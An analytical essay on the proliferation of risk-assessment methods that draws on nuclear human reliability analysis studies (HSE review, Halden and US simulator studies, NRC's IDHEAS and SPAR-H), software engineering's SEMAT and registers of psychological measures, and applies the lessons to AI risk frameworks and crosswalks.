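Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), wanted to work out which human reliability assessment (HRA) tools were acceptable, partly because companies might use one out of context. For *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, Bell and Holroyd (2009) searched for a month and found 72 tools and acronyms. They set 37 aside after a quick look, reviewed the other 35 in full, and judged 17 potentially useful at sites with major hazards.

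The drop from 72 to 17 overstates the reduction in competing methods, because the first 37 removed included databases, aviation tools and a tool for managing crew numbers. A fairer comparison is 17 of the remaining 35. Some of the 17 are also closely related. ASEP is a shortened version of THERP, a method from the American nuclear industry, and NARA is a nuclear version of HEART, a general method.

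Being on the list did not mean that a method was accurate. Bell and Holroyd relied mainly on published reviews and ran no tests of their own. They included two methods, CREAM and CODA, that they thought needed further development, and they noted that nobody had yet validated the newer "second generation" of methods empirically. A 1997 validation by Kirwan and colleagues had found THERP, HEART and a third method reasonably accurate, with none better than the others. That evidence gave regulators little basis for choosing a single method. The list makes it easier to find a suitable tool, but it is only advice and did not stop companies from using the other 18.

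### Predictions tested on reactor crews

A much stronger test took place at a research simulator in Halden, Norway. *The International HRA Empirical Study*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2014, describes how 14 crews of licensed operators handled simulated accidents and how well 13 teams of analysts predicted their performance. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, the staff who analysed their performance had not seen the predictions, and the assessors reviewed the predictions before they learned how the crews had done.

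The crews faced two kinds of accident, each with a simple and a complicated version. In one, a tube ruptures in a steam generator, and the crew has to work out which generator is leaking and isolate it. All the crews managed this in the simple version, but seven of the 14 did not in the complicated version, where radiation readings that would normally help them had failed.

The analysts' estimates for the same action varied widely, even though all the teams had the same detailed information. Some estimates for the hardest actions were much too low. In several cases, the team correctly described what would make an action difficult but did not raise its probability of failure to match. Other teams gave easy and hard actions similar probabilities of failure.

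Some methods have analysts write accounts of how a crew might go wrong. These accounts often anticipated what real crews did, but they didn't make the estimated probabilities more accurate. Other methods have analysts rate factors such as time pressure and training, and these worked better for analyzing how crews carry out an action than how they decide what to do.

No method was consistently the most accurate, and none was consistently cautious or optimistic. The lack of a consistently cautious method matters to regulators, who often assume that a particular method errs on the safe side and so is suitable for a first screening. A company looking for a lenient method also would not know in advance which to pick, but could find out by trying them all.

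Most of the teams also wrongly assumed that a crew that fails at one action becomes more likely to fail at the next. In the second kind of accident, in which the steam generators lose their water supply, some crews started emergency cooling too late to meet the first deadline, but all of those crews started it before the reactor core would have been damaged. If researchers had compared the methods only with each other, this shared assumption would have looked like reassuring agreement. Boring, Forester and colleagues list the comparison with data, rather than with other methods, among the features that set the study apart from earlier ones.

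The test was poor at measuring the probability of rare errors. All fourteen crews would succeed about 99% of the time if each had a 0.1% chance of failing, and 87% of the time if each had a 1% chance, so a perfect record barely distinguishes the two. According to the NRC report, the data provide little evidence about probabilities much below 5–10%. With one exception, only one team used each method, so a poor prediction could have been the team's fault rather than the method's.

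### Several teams for each method

*The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) addressed that problem by having two or three teams use each method. Nine teams used four methods to predict the performance of four crews at an American plant. Unlike the teams in the first study, these teams could visit the plant, watch a crew train and interview the trainers.

The predictions were better and varied less than in the first study. It is hard to say why, because several things had changed at once. The analysts had more information, they may have understood American crews better, and some of them had taken part in both studies.

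Some of the agreement was also superficial. Teams using the same method sometimes reached similar probabilities but disagreed about how much of the risk came from misunderstanding the situation and how much from carrying out the response. To reduce the risk, a plant might improve its displays if the analysts attributed most of it to misunderstanding, or rehearse the manual steps if they attributed most of it to execution. The teams had drawn different conclusions from their interviews with trainers and used different criteria for deciding when a crew would catch its own mistake. Some had also adjusted their method to make up for its known weaknesses. Analysts could therefore still get different answers even if their field dropped every method but one.

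### From one model to a suite

The NRC wanted fewer methods before the results of either study came out. In November 2006, its commissioners directed an advisory committee to work with staff to propose either a single model or guidance on when to use each model (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2021, *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)*). The staff chose the single model (Chang, Xing and DeJesus Segarra, 2021, *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*).

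The simulator studies showed that each method had useful parts and none was best overall, which strengthened the case for a hybrid. The resulting system, IDHEAS, combines features of earlier methods with research on cognition. Analysts using it consider five ways a task can go wrong: people may fail to notice something, misunderstand it, decide badly, act incorrectly or coordinate poorly with another team. Chang and colleagues report that the advisory committee was satisfied that IDHEAS met the 2006 request.

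But the single model has become a suite, with a general methodology, versions for particular uses, a database and software. The older method, SPAR-H (2005), also remains in use. Nineteen years after the request for one model or clear guidance, NRC's handbook *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) still allows its analysts to use either SPAR-H or IDHEAS-ECA, the version of IDHEAS for assessing events at plants.

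The choice of method can affect the answer even when analysts agree about the facts. SPAR-H multiplies the effects of adverse conditions, whereas IDHEAS adds them. Suppose the basic chance of an error is 0.1%, and each of three conditions would double it on its own. SPAR-H would give 0.1% × 2 × 2 × 2, or 0.8%. IDHEAS would add three increases of 0.1% to the original figure and give 0.4%. If the acceptable limit was 0.5%, the plant would exceed it under SPAR-H but not under IDHEAS.

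The handbook also limits this freedom by requiring analysts who put the chance of a single human failure below one in 100,000 to document their reasons and have an HRA specialist validate them. This rule makes unusually low estimates easy to notice, whichever method produced them.

IDHEAS-ECA still has problems with consistency. Chang (2024), in an update also called *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, writes that NRC analysts who tried it on standard plant models could not confidently rate some of the conditions, which have ten levels. The NRC is writing a desktop guide to help them. Smith (2025), in *Research Information Letter (RIL) 2024-17*, writes that in the same trial the analysts used two hypothetical events to examine how the new estimates could change regulatory decisions.

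A fair test of IDHEAS against the methods it might replace would need new crews, because the IDHEAS database already includes results from the simulator studies. Testing its predictions on those results would partly mean checking it against its own sources. The test would also need several teams per method, since the main hope for IDHEAS is that different analysts will get similar results.

People don't always use an official method. Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026), in *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors*, found eight publications from 2020 to 2025 that estimated human error for very small reactors. Only one used a formal HRA method, a version of SPAR-H that didn't adjust for working conditions. Some of these researchers may have judged that a full analysis would add little, because the designs are new and there is little data on how people work with such automated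 plants.

### A common core for software methods

Software engineers tried to describe their methods in common terms instead of testing them all. In *The SEMAT Initiative*, Jacobson, Meyer and Soley (2009) called for engineers to "re-found" their discipline on solid theory and proven principles. The vision statement for SEMAT (Software Engineering Method and Theory) lists as problems fads, a huge number of methods with "differences little understood and artificially magnified", and a lack of credible experiments.

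The founders' remedy was a set of widely agreed elements, which Jacobson calls a kernel. Teams could use the kernel to describe any method, then add the practices they wanted. According to an article on the software site InfoQ, the world's many methods are all combinations of perhaps a few hundred practices.

If methods are combinations of practices, researchers could do much less work by testing the practices instead. Ten optional practices make 1,023 possible methods, but testing each practice separately takes ten experiments. Researchers would need more experiments if practices depend on each other. For example, frequent releases may be safe only for a team that also tests its code automatically. The same approach could work for AI frameworks, many of which combine a list of risks, a rating scale and a policy.

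The Object Management Group, a standards consortium, published the core as a standard called Essence in 2014. Publication shows that a committee agreed on the terms, but it doesn't show that software teams use them or have dropped a method because of them. The core alone was never likely to eliminate many methods, because it gives supporters of each method a new way to describe that method.

### Registers of psychological measures

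Psychologists have a similar problem with registers. A register can help researchers find existing questionnaires, and Elson and colleagues propose guidelines for standardising measures so that others can reuse them. But a register that accepts every questionnaire keeps weak ones in use. A register would be more useful if each entry also listed the studies that had tested the measure and their results.

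### Translating between AI frameworks

For AI, most of the effort so far has gone into translating between the terms that different methods use. Golpayegani and colleagues, for instance, worked with the community group behind an existing data-protection vocabulary to add their two AI vocabularies to it. If a supplier listed a late sepsis alarm as a "risk source" and a hospital listed it as a "hazard", software could use such a vocabulary to match the two entries.

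The official standards that might settle the terms are late. The EU's AI Act sets essential requirements and leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies are writing. Golpayegani and colleagues report that the deadline has passed and the full list has not been published. They worked from international standards that are strong candidates for adoption, including ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management, and had to follow the Act through seven published versions. They also warn that the European standards may not use terms in quite the same way as the Act. If so, the standards' terms will have to be mapped to the Act's.

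Crosswalks are documents that show which parts of one framework correspond to parts of another. The American standards agency NIST has published several for its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023. With a crosswalk, a company can avoid writing the same assessment twice. Crosswalks are easier to maintain if every framework is mapped to one central document instead of to all the others. A crosswalk can also be part of one more framework. For example, the Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy, described by Golpayegani and colleagues, has ten main risks and 70 subcategories, and includes a mapping to the AI Act and to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI.

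NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 both call for an organisation to identify and manage its risks but let it choose the procedure, so they don't compete directly with hazard analyses. A hospital could follow either one and use STPA, FMEA or an unstructured discussion. An organisation can therefore comply with a widely accepted standard while using an untested method.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, makes frameworks more alike but also adds to their number. Each developer that signs the safety chapter writes its own framework, but all of them must consider four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Outsiders can then compare how companies handle the same risk, which is difficult when each company chooses its own list. Golpayegani and colleagues' vocabulary won't help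 with this comparison because it covers only AI systems, and the EU AI Act handles risk management for general-purpose models differently.

### Which levers have worked

| Lever | Effect on the number of methods | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shared test cases | None directly, but they show which parts are worth keeping | Two simulator studies exposed faults and influenced a new method |
| A regulator's list | Can retire methods if the regulator rejects results from others | HSE's review chose 17 of 35 tools, as advice; NRC analysts may use two methods |
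| Reporting rules | None, but lenient choices become easier to see | The NRC requires reasons for very low estimates; the effect on consistency is uncertain |
| Merged terminology | Combines vocabularies and leaves procedures alone | Two AI vocabularies joined a third; no test of whether users find more hazards |

Shared test cases have the best evidence behind them, but that evidence shows only that they reveal weaknesses in methods. After two studies and more than a decade of development, the number of methods had grown by one. Only a regulator or a large customer can retire a method outright, by refusing to accept its results, and the NRC has not done this to SPAR-H.

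These measures would probably work better in combination. An AI regulator could have several teams per method analyse the same set of systems with known faults, such as a hospital's booking agent, and accept only the methods whose users found enough of the faults. It would have to replace the systems regularly, since developers would otherwise adjust their methods to the test. It should also test new methods in the same way, because a list closed in 2009, when Bell and Holroyd published theirs, would have excluded IDHEAS as well as the methods that deserved exclusion.
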